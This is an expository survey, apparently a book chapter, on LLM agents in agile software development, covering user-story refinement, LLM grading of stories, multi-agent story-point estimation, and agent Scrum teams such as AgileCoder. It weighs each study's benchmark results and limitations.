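GPT-4's printer story also included an authentication process that nobody had asked for. One developer commented that it "seems to be out of scope of the US1" (the printer story), and another made a similar remark. Adding a requirement is a more serious fault than length. A secure connection is a reasonable thing to want, so a busy reviewer might let it through. Once it's in the acceptance criteria, someone has to design, build and test it, and postal workers may have to authenticate before they can print a label. GPT-4's version also scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5's on whether the story was technically achievable (3.83 against 4.00).

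Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a quality analyst agent to monitor the scope. It might catch some additions, but it can only recognise them if it knows what the team agreed to leave out, and teams often decide that in conversation without writing it down.

### What the test cannot show

The evidence supports only the conclusion that practitioners preferred the rewrites to two originals they considered weak. It doesn't show that agents are a good way to get such rewrites. The researchers didn't ask a human analyst to spend half an hour on the same two stories, so it is unclear whether the agents did better or worse than ordinary refinement. They also didn't give a single agent the same two documents and ask it for a better story. The gain may have come from the documents, or from having any second draft at all.

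Participants also knew which texts were the improved versions because the questionnaire asked about the improvements, and this may have raised the ratings a little. Nobody rated the originals on the seven statements, so the table can't show which qualities improved. Finally, no team built anything from these stories, so it's unclear whether GPT-4's longer version would have left developers with fewer questions or just given them more to read.

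### People and agents at four companies

The Tampere researchers continued this work in two papers. Sami, Waseem and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents to write new stories from a project description and prioritize them in *Early Results of an AI Multiagent System for Requirements Elicitation and Analysis*. Sami, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then added human feedback to the process in *Bridging Humans and LLMs* and tried it at two software consultancies, an energy provider and a logistics company.

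The requirements in this study describe how a company should adopt AI, though they are written as user stories. GPT-4o agents in the roles of AI strategist, compliance officer and business owner draft them from a vision statement and a plan. A person can approve, edit or delete each draft, or send it back with a comment. If a draft is sent back, the system adds the comment and the earlier output to the original prompt and generates a new draft. One draft, for example, called for "AI governance practices", and the version produced after feedback referred to the EU AI Act and the company's own ethical standards.

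Nine people used the system and filled in a questionnaire, and four of them also gave interviews. Seven found the requirements relevant, and six approved them after two rounds of feedback. At the logistics company, one participant received 21 drafts, removed a duplicate and merged overlapping ones, and ended up with 16 approved stories. Five of the nine reported missing requirements and four reported unnecessary ones.

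After feedback, the average rating for how well the requirements reflected the user's intent rose from 3.67 to 4.11, while the rating for clarity and wording fell from 4.00 to 3.67. Across nine people, that is a total of four points gained and three lost, which could easily be chance. Still, it is plausible that people made the agents' smoothly written first drafts more accurate but less clear by adding what they meant.

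For priorities, each of three agents ranks the whole list between three and ten times. The system compares the rankings with Kendall's tau,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of items, C is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. For every agent, it keeps the two rankings with the smallest average distance (1 − τ) from the agent's other attempts. The user picks one of them and decides how much weight each agent gets. This removes rankings that are flukes, but an agent can be perfectly consistent about the wrong priorities. Five participants agreed that the result matched their organisation's goals, and four were neutral. One complained that the system didn't show how it had calculated its scores.

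Sami and colleagues evaluated a system they had designed themselves and did not compare it with people working alone or with a single agent. Two interviewees reported trouble with larger inputs. One said the system lost focus, and the other found it hard to group requirements or remove duplicates once there were more than a hundred.

### Can a model grade a story?

Agents need to recognise a bad story before they can refine a backlog without a person reading every draft. Several studies from 2026 tested whether models newer than those ALAS used can do this.

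Hernández-Agüero, Quesada-López and Chaves-Sánchez, in *LLM-Assisted INVEST Evaluation and Improvement of User Stories*, reused ALAS's prompt formulas with GPT-5.1 on 49 real stories from a system for managing university scholarships. The study replicates the group's earlier work on a different project. Three requirements engineers, each with more than 15 years of experience, and GPT-5.1 rated every story from 1 to 5 on the six INVEST properties. The model then rewrote the stories, using a prompt that simulated a conversation between a requirements engineer and a product owner. The engineers and the model rated the rewritten stories again.

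GPT-5.1's scores hardly changed over six runs on the original stories. On every property, they were within one point of the experts' median for at least 94% of the stories. Because most of the stories were good and most of the scores were high, this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Rank correlation, which measures how similarly the model and the experts ordered the stories, ranged from 0.50 for independence to 0.73 for value.

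After the rewrite, the experts' median rating was 5 on all six properties. In a paired comparison of 42 stories, their ratings rose significantly for negotiable, estimable, small and testable, but not for independent or valuable. The value ratings had little room to rise. Experts also checked the rewrites during the process, so the improvement isn't due to the model alone. Again, there was no human rewrite for comparison. GPT-5.1 was stricter than the experts about size. It split five stories, and the backlog grew from 49 to 65 items. Smaller stories are easier to finish in a sprint, but a longer backlog takes more work to order and track.

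Silva (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of User Stories*, tested whether models can find specific defects. The study compared three OpenAI models with AQUSA, an older program that checks stories against fixed rules, on 182 stories from three industrial datasets. GPT-5-mini had a recall of 0.81, which means that it found 81% of the defects. Its F1 score was 0.62. F1 combines recall R with precision P, the share of reported defects that are real:

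F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Solving for P gives a precision of about 0.50, compared with 0.61 for AQUSA, so roughly half of GPT-5-mini's warnings were false alarms. GPT-4 missed too many defects, and the larger GPT-5 often reported defects that didn't exist and gave unstable results. Silva recommends running the rule-based check first, then a small language model.

For a related workshop paper at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, Silva's group had each model assess all 182 stories five times, and found that some models' assessments varied more than others'. This fits with GPT-5.1's consistent results in the scholarship study, where it had a low temperature, a detailed prompt and only numbers from 1 to 5 to choose from. Stability depends on the set-up as well as the model, and a team can easily measure it by running the same check several times.

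In *DeepQuali*, the smallest of these studies, Trendowicz, Seifert and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o assess five user stories from each of two small German software companies. One company was building a portal for online health courses, and the other a system for managing vehicle data. The model rated each story on the INVEST properties from 1 to 4, explained its ratings, listed problems and judged whether the story was ready to implement. Two experts from each company rated the same stories separately.

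The two experts at each company didn't agree very well. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.36 at one company and 0.46 at the other. GPT-4o's agreement with them therefore depended heavily on the expert. On value, it gave the same rating as one expert for all five stories and as another for none. On testability, it never matched three of the four experts, and the experts were generally harsher than the model. Exact matching is a strict measure because a rating that is off by one point counts as a miss. With five stories, each match moves the score by 20 percentage points.

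Trendowicz and colleagues nevertheless report that the experts largely agreed with the assessments. In guided workshops, experts at one company mostly rated GPT-4o's output 3 or 4 out of 4, though those at the other were less positive. The two findings are compatible because accepting a reasonable explanation is easier than arriving at the same rating independently, so people have good reason to form their own opinion of a story before they read the model's.

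The experts liked the explanations but thought the model looked for problems even where there were none. They also pointed out that nobody can judge whether a story is independent without seeing the rest of the backlog, which GPT-4o didn't have. Fraunhofer IESE recommends using the output as a checklist before refinement and again before sprint planning, and leaving the decision to the team.

### Why a good story can be the wrong one

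Suppose that the library's renewal story passes every check. It is small and testable, and its benefit is clear: borrowers won't have to phone the desk. Then a librarian mentions that most callers don't want to renew. They phone because they have forgotten when their books are due. An e-mail reminder would help them more and would probably take less work. A model can check whether a story names a plausible benefit, but it can't tell from the story's text whether borrowers want that benefit.

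ALAS's questionnaire had the same limitation. None of its seven statements covers whether the function is worth building, and the stories were synthetic in any case.

Checking the stories in a backlog also can't reveal missing ones. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025) compared stories from GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama with those written by analysts at an IT consulting company, and several of the analysts' stories had no counterpart from any model. *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026) found that the best models' stories were as good as expert-written ones or slightly better, but the models had difficulty making each story independent and unique.

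*Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence on coverage. Analyst agents based on ten models interviewed a customer agent about a summer camp system and then wrote 14,540 user stories. Stories from Claude 3 Opus covered 96% of a set written by experts, compared with 53% for stories by students who had done the same exercise with a human customer. But both the customer agent and the human customer had been given the experts' stories. The agents were good at getting answers from a customer who already knew them. Real customers often don't know the answers, and then it helps to have people who approach the problem differently. The students' sets of stories overlapped very little with one another, while each model's repeated runs were much more alike. Fewer of the models' stories met all the quality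 criteria, although their average scores were good.

For *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer*, Steghöfer (2026) interviewed eight product owners at XITASO, a German software company where he is head of research. All eight used AI, and seven used it for backlog refinement, the most common use. One got a story that assumed users must register every time they log in. Like the authentication step at Austrian Post, this was a familiar feature in a place where it made no sense. The product owners still set priorities and estimated effort themselves because the tools weren't reliable at either, though other researchers have built agents specifically for estimation.

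So the product owner still has to find out what users need, decide what comes first and remove what nobody asked for. The conversation with the developers also matters. One of Steghöfer's interviewees connected the coding agent Claude Code to the project's issue tracker and source code, and could then check whether a requirement was feasible without waiting for a refinement meeting. But the developers then see only the finished story and miss the discussion behind it. Another interviewee reported that AI hadn't changed the number of refinement rounds.

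Steghöfer warns that a product owner who writes stories faster than the customer can respond to them may commit the team to the wrong requirements sooner than before. Ten polished stories a day do little for the library if the librarians see new pages only at the sprint review every two weeks.

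## Effort estimation: agents that discuss story points

The product owners at XITASO kept estimation for themselves because their AI tools were unreliable at it. Bui, Dam and Hoda (2025), in *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation*, give agents a seat in the meeting where a team estimates its stories. Each agent proposes a number of story points, explains it, and discusses it with developers and other agents until everyone agrees. They call the system SEEAgent, for Software Effort Estimation Agent. (ALMAS, a system built for a company's own development tools, also has an estimating step.)

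### Why teams argue about numbers

Many agile teams estimate with a card game called Planning Poker. The product owner presents a story and the team asks questions about it. Everyone then picks a card from a series such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, and they all reveal their cards at once. If the numbers differ, people explain their choices and pick again. The process is slow. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (Maha, Rahman and Roy, 2026) cites a typical time of five to ten minutes per item.

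Players keep their cards hidden at first to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stick close to a number one has already seen. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), a study of anchoring among programmers, mentions this rule as an advantage of the game. The rule protects only the first estimate, because a senior or dominant colleague can still sway the others once discussion starts.

Teams accept that risk because the discussion is often more useful than the estimate. Suppose a front-end developer plays 2 for the library's renewal page and a back-end developer plays 8. The first is thinking of a button, while the second knows that the catalogue service can't yet report whether someone has reserved a book. Averaging the cards to 5 would hide the problem. A wide gap can also mean that the story is vague and needs rewriting before anyone estimates it.

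### How an agent plays

Bui and colleagues describe each agent as having a long-term and a short-term memory. The long-term memory is the language model itself, including anything it has learned from the team's past estimates. The short-term memory is the prompt, which holds the agent's role, the rules of the game, the story and the messages so far. It can also include past stories with their points. An agent can either send a chat message or submit an estimate, and the model writes a short "thought" before each action so that people can check its reasoning afterwards.

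A session runs as follows:

1. The product owner introduces a story, and the platform sends it to the agents with the players' messages.
2. Each agent either asks a question or submits an estimate. Its prompt contains no estimates from the others yet.
3. The team compares the numbers. If they are all the same, it moves on to the next story.
4. If they differ, each agent receives the other players' estimates and the conversation. Its instructions are to justify its view with similar past stories and to consider the others' estimates.
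5. People and agents estimate again, until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds.

In symbols, agent i's estimate in a later round t is

Êᵢ(t) = M(Q, S, {Êⱼ(t−1)}, H(t−1)),

where M is the model, Q the story, S the short-term memory, {Êⱼ(t−1)} the other players' previous estimates and H(t−1) the conversation up to that point.

Points differ from team to team, so a model also has to learn the local scale. According to Mountain Goat Software's *What Are Agile Story Points?*, some teams use 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and others use 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. For a project with a long history, Bui and colleagues fine-tune the model, training it further on old stories and their points. To save computation, they freeze the model's 8 billion parameters and train about 21 million new ones. For a new project, they put a few estimated stories into the prompt.

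### How far off the estimates were

The main measure is mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between an estimate and the true value:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|,

where n is the number of stories, yᵢ is the number of points the team gave story i and ŷᵢ is the estimate. If the true values are 3, 5 and 8 and the estimates are 5, 5 and 5, the errors are 2, 0 and 3, and the MAE is 5/3, or about 1.67 points. The estimator in this example hasn't read the stories. It answers 5 every time, and its error still looks respectable.

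Bui and colleagues tested a single agent on four open-source projects. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, before and after fine-tuning. The competitors were three earlier systems that learn from a project's past stories: Deep-SE and GPT2SP, which use only the text, and Fine-SE, which adds features chosen by experts. These are the mean absolute errors, in story points:

| Project | Stories | Deep-SE | GPT2SP | Fine-SE | Llama, untuned | Llama, fine-tuned |
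|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Management | 4,320 | 4.79 | 4.30 | 4.63 | 17.05 | 4.25 |
| Mesos | 414 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 7.40 | 1.22 |
| Talend Data Quality | 73 | 4.22 | 5.74 | 4.66 | 7.13 | 5.13 |
| Usergrid | 100 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.83 | 11.30 | 0.35 |

The fine-tuned agent had the lowest error on three projects. On Data Management its lead over GPT2SP was not statistically significant (p = 0.061), and on Talend Data Quality both Deep-SE and Fine-SE did better. The two smallest projects had tiny test sets. The shares of estimates that Bui and colleagues report as within 50% of the true value are consistent with 20 stories for Usergrid and 15 for Talend Data Quality. If those sizes are right, the agent's total error on Usergrid was about two story points lower than GPT2SP's. GPT2SP may also be a weak baseline. Maha and colleagues left it out of their comparison because a replication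 had found a bug that made its published results unreliable, and Bui and colleagues reran the published code.

Most of the benefit of fine-tuning probably came from learning the scale. No story in Usergrid has more than 8 points, so the untuned model's average error of 11.3 means its estimates were often far above that maximum.

The table doesn't compare the agent with a baseline that gives every story the same estimate. *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022), a replication of Deep-SE, compares Deep-SE with constant guesses at the mean and the median. The summary statistics that Bui and colleagues publish allow a partial check, if the test stories resemble the rest. In Data Management, the mean is 7.91 points and the median is 3. Guessing 3 every time would be off by at least 7.91 − 3 = 4.91 points on average, and no other constant does better, so the agent has a lower average error than any constant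 guess. For Usergrid, the statistics only show that the average error of guessing 3 is between 0.31 and 1.2 points, so the agent's error of 0.35 might be hardly better than that of a constant guess.

None of these figures involves a discussion, because Bui and colleagues tested the agent alone to make the comparison with the older systems fair. They therefore have no evidence that discussion makes the estimates more accurate.

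### Twelve developers try it

For the human study, Bui and colleagues recruited 12 people with software experience through their professional networks. Each session included three of them, two agents and the paper's first author as product owner. They spent about half an hour estimating stories for a simplified online shop. One agent played a front-end developer and the other a back-end developer. Both ran on gpt-4o-mini, a different model from the one in the accuracy test, and their prompts included past stories.

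Afterwards, eight of the 12 participants agreed that the agents' estimates had helped the group reach consensus efficiently, and seven thought the agents had raised useful points about risks. Ten found the agents' responses clear. All 12 believed that AI could benefit teams in estimation, but only four thought an agent could replace an expert. Several liked that the agents referred to past stories, and participants suggested that the agents should also see the source code and infrastructure. This suggestion is sensible because the catalogue problem in the library example would be visible in the code but not in the story.

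These are opinions given after one short session with a new tool, and one of the tool's designers ran the session. There was no session without agents, so nobody knows whether three people alone would have agreed just as quickly. Nobody built the shop's stories to compare the work with the estimates.

### Habits in the record

A low error means that the agent's estimates are close to the team's, but the team's estimates may not reflect the work involved. *On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort* (Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro, 2022) compared story points with development time for 37,440 stories from 37 open-source projects. The correlation was strong in only 7% of the projects, medium in 58% and low in 35%, and the estimators misjudged the effort in 78% of cases.

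The past estimates a model has to learn from can vary widely, even for similar tasks. Maha and colleagues' system looks up similar past tasks and passes them to a small Llama model, much as SEEAgent's prompt asks for arguments from similar stories. For a task that updated one software library, it found three earlier updates of the same library, which the team had given 8, 3 and 1 points. There may have been good reasons for the differences, but they aren't obvious from the text. Across 23 projects, this method was not significantly better than older ones.

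An agent that copies a team's estimating habits can still be useful. If the team underestimates all its work by the same factor, it also completes fewer points per sprint, so its plans still work out. Problems arise when the errors are uneven. For example, an agent trained on the estimates of a team that always underestimates database work will do the same, and will defend the low number with examples from the team's past.

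Newer models need less of this history. In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 16 projects. With no examples, DeepSeek-V3.2's estimates had an average correlation of 0.38 with the teams' points, compared with 0.33 for the better of two systems trained on 80% of each project's data. Five examples spread across the project's scale raised the correlation to 0.45. The models were generally better at ranking stories than at matching a team's scale, which again suggests that each team sets its own scale. The projects are public and old, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Even if they did not, a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in points.

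### Two agents, one model

When the front-end and back-end developers disagree about the estimate for the renewal page, each knows something that the other doesn't. SEEAgent's two agents in the human study had the same model, past stories and new story. They differed only in the prompt line that assigned their role, so if both estimate 5 points, the second estimate adds very little information.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) provides a theoretical reason for doubting that discussion among such agents helps. In its model of debate, each agent adjusts its belief in response to its peers, and if pₜ is its belief in the correct answer after round t, then under certain conditions

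E[pₜ₊₁ | pₜ] = pₜ.

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In any one debate the agents may all move towards the right answer or all towards the wrong one, but on average debate brings them no closer to the right one. In the paper's experiments, too, most of the gain came from a majority vote, which needs no debate. Three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 65% of the time. The gain would be smaller for copies of one model.

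*Multi-agent decision making* (2026) argues that votes and debates can't extract more information than the agents jointly have, and usually extract less. By this argument, the agents need to know different things for their discussion to be worthwhile. Bui and colleagues propose giving the front-end agent interface design knowledge and the back-end agent database code, but their human study used only the role descriptions. The theory doesn't cover the human team members, who bring facts that no agent has. An agent that asks the back-end developer the right question could be useful even if its own estimate is poor.

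### Who moves towards whom?

Most participants reported reaching consensus faster, which one would also expect if people simply gave in to the agents. The agents write fluently, never tire and can cite past stories on demand. Two of the five estimators use the same model, so they may well start out in agreement. The team moves on only when all the estimates match, so three developers who agree on 5 have to keep talking while an agent still estimates 8.

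*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that project managers often anchor on low first estimates of time and cost. The closest evidence on anchoring to AI advice comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made a numerical estimate from an image, saw an AI system's figure and then gave a final answer. The AI's figure influenced that answer almost as much as their own first judgment did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Moving towards good advice is reasonable, but in a planning meeting the person who gives way may be the only one who knows the part of the system being discussed.

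The developers could also influence the agents, which are instructed to consider everyone else's estimates. Bui and colleagues report no figures on influence in either direction, although comparing each player's first and last estimates would be a simple start. A better experiment would make the agent argue for 3 points in some randomly chosen sessions and for 8 in others, then compare the developers' final estimates. Until someone runs it, a cautious team could let the agents list similar past stories but hide the agents' estimates until the developers have agreed on their own.

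### Points for work that an agent does

Story points began as a measure of human effort, but a coding agent may now write most of the renewal page. In *ACEM*, El-Ramly (2026) proposes converting points into a cost forecast that covers the tokens the models use, the human work of overseeing and correcting the models, and the infrastructure. The forecast includes factors for rejected work and for the growing context that an agent has to reread. El-Ramly leaves the values of the constants open and has not yet tested the method on project data.

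Converting story points to tokens looks difficult. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on eight models on 500 real software issues, which experts had sorted by how long a developer would need. Kendall's tau between the experts' ratings and the tokens used was only 0.32. About 7% of the issues rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour. Even among four runs of the same agent on the same issue, the run that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the run that used the fewest.

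Asking the agents for a forecast doesn't solve this. In the same study, their predictions of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were consistently too low. By contrast, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models overestimated how long their own tasks would take by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds. Perhaps they were repeating how long a person would need.

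Tokens may be the wrong thing to estimate, because people's time is often scarcer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied data from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), 16 of 20 developers who build such agents reported faster coding, but the effort had shifted to reviewing and evaluating. A point could then stand for the human attention a story needs, which would change the order of the backlog as well as the scale. Renaming a field on forty pages and changing how the library calculates fines might both have been five-point stories in 2023. With an agent, the renaming could need almost no attention, but someone still has to check the changes to the fines line by line.

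The change also makes past estimates less reliable for training an estimating agent. Shore (2026) points out in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that people give smaller estimates when they expect to use AI. A five-point estimate from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore describe different amounts of work, and a model trained on both can't distinguish them unless the team recorded who was going to do the work. To measure what AI contributes, Shore recommends collecting the estimate before deciding at random whether to use AI for the task.

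## AgileCoder: a Scrum team made of agents

In AgileCoder, agents fill every role on the team, whereas SEEAgent joins a human team for one meeting. A person supplies only the request, and the agents write the backlog, plan the sprints, write and test the code, and decide when the product is finished.

Two earlier systems gave agents jobs in a simulated company. *ChatDev* (2023) divides a project into design, coding and testing. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists its seven roles, which range from chief executive to tester. In the design phase, the chief executive agent works with a chief technology officer agent. In *MetaGPT* (2023), agents pass on documents according to standard operating procedures, written instructions for what each role must produce. A product manager agent writes a requirements document, an architect agent turns it into a design, and an engineer agent writes the code. Both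 systems follow the waterfall model, in which one phase ends before the next begins.

Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2024) noted in *AgileCoder* that about 70% of professional teams use agile methods, and argued that a single pass through the development phases oversimplifies how those teams work. At FPT Software, a Vietnamese IT company, they built a team of agents that works in sprints.

### A sprint without people

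Suppose someone asks AgileCoder for the library's renewal page. The Product Manager agent, which does the job of Scrum's Product Owner, writes a product backlog with tasks and acceptance criteria. The Scrum Master agent checks whether the tasks are feasible and can ask for changes. (In a human Scrum team, the developers would judge that.) Each sprint then has four phases:

1. **Planning.** The Product Manager selects tasks for the sprint and takes into account what went wrong in earlier ones. The Scrum Master comments on the plan.
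2. **Development.** The Developer writes the code, with a short description of every function. The Senior Developer reads it without running it, in three steps. The first looks for basic faults such as empty functions and missing imports, the second checks that the code covers the sprint's tasks, and the third compares it with the acceptance criteria and looks for bugs.
3. **Testing.** The Tester writes tests and a plan for running them. Whenever one fails, the Developer gets the error report and corrects the code.
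4. **Review.** The Tester runs the whole program and writes a report. The Product Manager compares the results so far with the product backlog and either ends the project or plans another sprint.

At the end of the project, the Scrum Master writes instructions for installing and running the program. Nguyen and colleagues assign the decision to end the project to the Product Manager in one passage and to the Scrum Master in another.

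### Two agents at a time

Although the team has five roles, only two agents talk to each other at any time, an arrangement that ChatDev also uses. One is the instructor and the other the assistant. After t exchanges, the record of their conversation is

Sₜ = [(i₁, a₁), (i₂, a₂), …, (iₜ, aₜ)],

where each i is an instruction and each a is the assistant's reply. The instructor's model reads this record and produces the next instruction, and the assistant's model then produces a reply. The conversation ends when a reply meets the stopping condition or the pair reaches a limit on messages.

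The program saves the outcome of each conversation and the status of every task in a shared pool. Later conversations receive only the parts they need. The Product Manager might get the backlog and the list of failed tasks, while a Developer fixing a bug gets the code around it. Because later agents see only the result of earlier conversations, this could reduce the inconsistent naming that Szczepanik and Chudziak saw in their design teams. But later agents don't see why the earlier pair rejected an alternative, so they may propose it again.

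### Which files to test again

After a change, the Tester should rerun only the tests that the change could affect. AgileCoder finds these tests with a code dependency graph, which an ordinary program updates whenever the code changes. Each node in the graph is a file, and an arrow points from each file to every file it imports code from.

Take an application with three files. The first, main.py, starts the program and imports user_manager.py, which adds and removes users. That file in turn imports user.py, which defines what a user is:

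main.py → user_manager.py → user.py

If the Developer changes user_manager.py, main.py may stop working because it relies on functions in that file. The change can't break user.py in the same way, since user.py uses nothing from user_manager.py. In general, the files to test are

⋃ (f(n) ∪ {n}), for all n in F,

where F is the set of changed files and f(n) is the set of files that import n, directly or through other files. The order matters too. The Tester starts with the files that others depend on, so that a fault in user_manager.py shows up there first and not as a puzzling failure in main.py.

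| Changed file | Files to test, in order |
|---|---|
| user.py | user.py, user_manager.py, main.py |
| user_manager.py | user_manager.py, main.py |
| main.py | main.py |

The graph also helps with repairs. When a Python program crashes, it prints a list of the calls that led to the error. AgileCoder takes the file names from this list, looks up related files in the graph and gives the Developer only those. According to Nguyen and colleagues, ChatDev and MetaGPT often load the entire codebase into the prompt, which fails once the codebase exceeds the model's context window.

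Files can depend on each other through shared data as well as imports. If the renewal page stores due dates in a new format, a reminder script that reads the same database may fail, although neither file imports the other. The graph mainly records imports, so it would not show that the script needs testing.

### Results with the models of 2023 and 2024

Nguyen and colleagues used two standard sets of short Python problems, HumanEval with 164 and MBPP with 427. The measure is pass@1, the share of problems that the first submitted program solves. More generally, if a system writes n programs for a problem and c of them are correct, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs is correct is

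pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n.

| Model | System | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Model alone | 60.3 | 52.2 |
| | ChatDev | 61.79 | 74.80 |
| | MetaGPT | 62.80 | 74.73 |
| | AgileCoder | 70.53 | 80.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Model alone | 75.9 | 80.4 |
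| | ChatDev | 76.83 | 70.96 |
| | AgileCoder | 79.27 | 84.31 |
| GPT-4 | Model alone | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| | MetaGPT | 85.9 | 87.7 |
| | AgileCoder | 90.85 | – |

AgileCoder beat the other systems in every comparison the table allows. But GPT-4 alone scored almost ten percentage points higher on HumanEval than AgileCoder's team of GPT-3.5 agents, and less than a point lower on MBPP. Anyone who could afford GPT-4 in 2024 could get most of the benefit without building a team. With Claude 3 Haiku, ChatDev scored nine points lower on MBPP than the model alone.

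Each of these problems needs only one short function, which doesn't call for a five-role team. Nguyen and colleagues therefore put together ProjectDev, a set of 14 small applications that includes games, a video player and a customer database. Each system attempted every task three times with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Experienced developers ran the programs and checked them against a list of requirements. A program's score is the percentage of requirements it meets, and a program that doesn't start scores zero.

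| Average per program, except errors | ChatDev | MetaGPT | AgileCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 32.79% | 7.73% | 57.79% |
| Running time | 120 s | 48 s | 444 s |
| Tokens | 7,440 | 3,029 | 36,818 |
| Cost | $0.12 | $0.02 | $0.44 |
| Errors that stopped programs from running (total) | 6 | 32 | 0 |

This is a clearer win, but AgileCoder used about five times as many tokens as ChatDev and twelve times as many as MetaGPT. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the other two systems with the same number of tokens, which they could have done, for instance, by letting ChatDev make five attempts and keeping the best program.

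Extra attempts can matter a great deal. He and colleagues asked ChatDev, also running on GPT-3.5, for two games. Snake failed on the first attempt and worked on the second, with every feature in the prompt. For Tetris, they submitted the same prompt ten times. The first nine versions weren't playable, even though ChatDev has a reviewer and a tester. The tenth was playable but didn't remove completed rows, an essential feature that the prompt had asked for. Each attempt took only a little over a minute and cost about two cents, so the harder part is finding out which one worked.

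He and colleagues conclude that such systems handle moderately complex tasks well and are promising for quick prototypes. That conclusion is generous, because the system needed two attempts to build Snake, a game with many versions online that a model could learn from.

### Tests, review and the graph

To find out which parts of AgileCoder mattered, Nguyen and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the losses in percentage points:

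| Removed part | GPT-3.5, HumanEval | GPT-3.5, MBPP | Haiku, HumanEval | Haiku, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints after the first | 1.02 | 2.47 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Writing tests | 8.33 | 5.28 | 6.10 | 4.45 |
| Code review | 1.63 | 5.51 | 4.27 | 3.75 |

Sprints are the most agile part of the design, but limiting the team to one sprint lowered scores by only about two points on average, compared with about six for removing tests and nearly four for removing review. On HumanEval with GPT-3.5, the loss was fewer than two problems out of 164, which is perhaps unsurprising for problems that can be solved in a dozen lines. Even on the larger ProjectDev tasks, however, the team used only 1.64 sprints on average, so at least a third of the runs ended after a single sprint and were in effect waterfall development with good testing.

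The form of the review also mattered. The GPT-3.5 team scored 67.68% on HumanEval when the Senior Developer had to check everything in one step, 68.90% with no review, and 70.53% with the three-step review.

The dependency graph had the largest effect. Without it, the average score on ProjectDev fell from 57.50% to 23.38%, and 11 runs exceeded the model's context limit. The lower average excludes the tasks with that problem, so the true loss was probably greater. Even so, that average is below the 32.79% that ChatDev scored with its waterfall process. The comparison is rough because the sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that the sprints and Scrum roles alone would not have beaten ChatDev on these tasks. AgileCoder's advantage seems to come more from a conventional program that keeps track of imports.

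### One model, three processes

Comparing AgileCoder with ChatDev and MetaGPT can't isolate the effect of the process, because the systems differ in too many other ways. *SOEN-101* (Lin, Kim and Chen, 2024) comes closer with FlowGen, which runs three processes on the same version of GPT-3.5. All three use a requirements engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester, with nearly identical prompts. In the waterfall version, the agents work in that order. In the test-driven version, the tester writes the tests before the developer starts. The Scrum version adds a Scrum Master and sprint meetings, where every agent comments on the task and the Scrum Master turns the comments into user stories.

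Lin and colleagues ran each version five times, and the table gives the average pass@1 in percent. The two "ET" columns use the same problems with many more tests.

| System | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 64.4 | 49.8 | 77.5 | 53.9 |
| Waterfall | 69.5 | 59.4 | 76.3 | 51.1 |
| Test-driven | 69.8 | 60.0 | 76.8 | 52.8 |
| Scrum | 75.2 | 65.5 | 82.5 | 56.7 |
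| CodeT | 75.7 | 66.9 | 79.9 | 56.7 |

Scrum was the best of the three processes on every benchmark. The other two were slightly worse than the bare model on MBPP. CodeT's results, in the last row, complicate the case for agile because they don't differ significantly from Scrum's except on MBPP, where Scrum was better. CodeT has no roles, meetings or user stories. It has the model write several programs and a set of tests, then picks the program that passes the most tests. Adding this selection step to the Scrum team gave the best results, up to 83.8% on MBPP.

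Lin and colleagues also removed activities one by one. Removing testing lowered the Scrum team's score by 14 points on HumanEval and 26 on MBPP. Removing sprint meetings lowered it by only 1.6 and 3.1 points. Without the meetings, the team still scored three to four points higher than the waterfall team, so something else must explain the rest of Scrum's lead.

The Scrum team may have scored higher partly because it wrote less cautious code. One MBPP problem asks for a function that checks whether a dictionary is empty, but the benchmark's test passes it a set, a different type of data. The bare model's simple function accepted the set and passed. The waterfall and test-driven teams wrote functions that rejected anything except a dictionary, as the problem asked, and failed. They also gave the function a clearer name, so the test couldn't find it. On both benchmarks, the Scrum team's code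 contained less error handling than the waterfall team's, so it may have failed in this way less often. If so, part of its lead comes from faults in the tests. Lin and colleagues estimate that all three versions would score above 90% on corrected benchmarks.

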